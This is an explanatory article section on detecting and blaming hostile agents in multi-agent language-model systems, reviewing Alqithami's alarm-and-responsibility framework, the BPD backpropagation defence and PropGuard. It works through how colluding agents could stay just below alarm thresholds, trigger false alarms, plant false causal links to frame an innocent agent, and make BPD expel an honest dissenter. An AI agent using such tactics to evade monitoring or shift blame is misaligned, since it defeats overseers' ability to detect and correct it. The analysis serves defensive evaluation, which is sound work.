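Alqithami assumes that hostile agents know the alarm thresholds and may collude or stay just below them, but reports no accuracy figures for either tactic. The only evidence on collusion is a description of one episode in which a group of agents repeatedly made near-maximum requests. The alarm went off and the framework reduced the violations, but these agents weren't trying to hide. In an earlier version of the paper, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025), the framework prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of the tested configurations, but that figure doesn't show how often it identified the right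 agents.

The alarm's formula shows how agents could stay below the threshold. At each step, the framework updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + measurement − baseline − slack)

The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the measurement is inequality between agents, with a baseline of 0.30 and a slack of 0.05. If a group holds inequality at 0.34, each step adds −0.01 to the total, so the total never grows. Without an alarm, the framework doesn't rank any agents. Attackers could also set off false alarms to raise the threshold, because the framework raises it when alarms become too frequent.

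Besides approximate Shapley values, Alqithami gives a simpler rule for scoring responsibility in live use. Each path of arrows from an agent's action to the harmful event adds 0.8 raised to the number of arrows in the path to that agent's score, and the framework then rescales the agents' scores to add up to 1. The responsibility score also has a weakness, because the arrows come from Granger tests, which show prediction but not necessarily causation.

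If two attackers always wait for an innocent agent to act before doing harm, the tests could produce an arrow from the innocent agent to each attacker.

| Agent | Paths to the harm | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent agent | Two paths of two arrows | 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 | 0.44 |
| Each attacker | One path of one arrow | 0.80 | 0.28 |

The innocent agent ranks first. With ten attackers, its share would still be 0.44, and each attacker's would fall to about 0.06. Alqithami leaves to future work the case of adversaries that create false causal arrows.

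### Scoring backwards from the final decision

In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the ranking comes from patterns of agreement. The method, BPD, applies to teams of language models that discuss a question over several rounds. It treats each agent in each round as a separate node and works as follows:

1. A separate language model scores each message by comparing it with what the recipient wrote next. Agreement scores 1, disagreement −1 and a neutral response 0.
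2. In the last round, each agent scores 1 if its answer matches the team's final answer and −1 if it doesn't.
3. Working backwards, BPD scores each earlier node by multiplying each message's score by its recipient's score and averaging the results:

node's score = average of (message score × recipient's score)

4. BPD averages each agent's scores over all rounds and finds the average distance between that agent and the others. If the distance is 1.5 or more, it treats the agent as hostile and removes its messages.

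Suppose one of five agents argues for a wrong answer and convinces nobody. Its messages score −1 with recipients that score 1, so its average is −1. The honest agents average 1, because even the attacker's disagreement adds −1 × −1 = 1 to their scores. The attacker's distance from the others is 2 and each honest agent's is 0.5, so BPD removes only the attacker.

Wu and colleagues tested BPD on multiple-choice questions, using GPT-4o for all the agents. BPD identified the attackers in 90.7% of cases when five equal agents discussed each question, and in 93.3% when two more agents gave those five feedback. Flagging the agent with the lowest direct scores, without tracing influence backwards, was 6 to 8 percentage points less accurate. Raising BPD's threshold from 1.5 to 1.7 cut detection to 47%.

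But these averages include many attacks that failed. Without a defence, the five equal agents still answered 76% of the questions correctly under attack, compared with 88% when nobody attacked. An investigator of a harmful outcome sees only the attacks that worked. Wu and colleagues expect a successful attacker to stand out as well, because its score becomes unusually high. The formula doesn't guarantee this, since it measures only how far an agent is from the others, not in which direction.

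Suppose five agents, one of them an attacker, hold a three-round discussion in which they all read each other's messages. After the first round, the attacker persuades three of the other four. The team gives the wrong answer, and one honest agent still disagrees with it.

| Agent | Score in each round | Average | Distance from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Each persuaded agent | −1, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
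| Honest dissenter | −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 1.5 |

BPD would remove the one agent that was right and keep the attacker.

BPD also sometimes flags agents that are merely easy to mislead. Wu and colleagues point out that removing these agents protects the team's answer even when BPD misses the attacker. Flagging them is therefore sensible in a defence, but in an investigation it would be a false accusation.

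*PropGuard* (2026), another defence, faces a similar problem. In its worked example, a trained classifier gives three attackers a risk score of 1.0 in every round. The honest agents start at 0 but reach 0.62–0.93 by the third round because the attackers have influenced them. *PropGuard* therefore looks for the earliest harmful message from each suspect. An attacker could exploit this preference for early messages by letting a misled agent speak first.

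### Attackers that know the scoring rule

Wu and colleagues gave hostile agents BPD's scoring method, the team's layout and their neighbours' current scores. The agents could then, for instance, alternate between right and wrong answers or hide signs of disagreement. Detection fell to 81% in the team of equals and 82% in the team with advisers, and to below 70% on chemistry questions in both. The teams' accuracy fell less, to 83% and 85%, from 86% and 87% under the ordinary attack.

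This is better evidence than a test against attackers that know nothing about the defence, but it has limits. Wu and colleagues don't state how many agents were hostile in each run, and they exclude attacks by more agents than such a system can be expected to tolerate. Their attackers worked from a description of the rule and a set of tactics, and an attacker that had practised against BPD thousands of times might do much better.

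More importantly for an investigator, these agents were trying to spoil the answer without getting caught. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Alqithami tested attackers that tried to get a particular innocent agent blamed. Such a test would give the attackers the scoring rule and the name of a victim, then count how often the victim ranked first. An operator that plans to use a ranking as evidence can plant attackers in its own system and run this test before a real attack.
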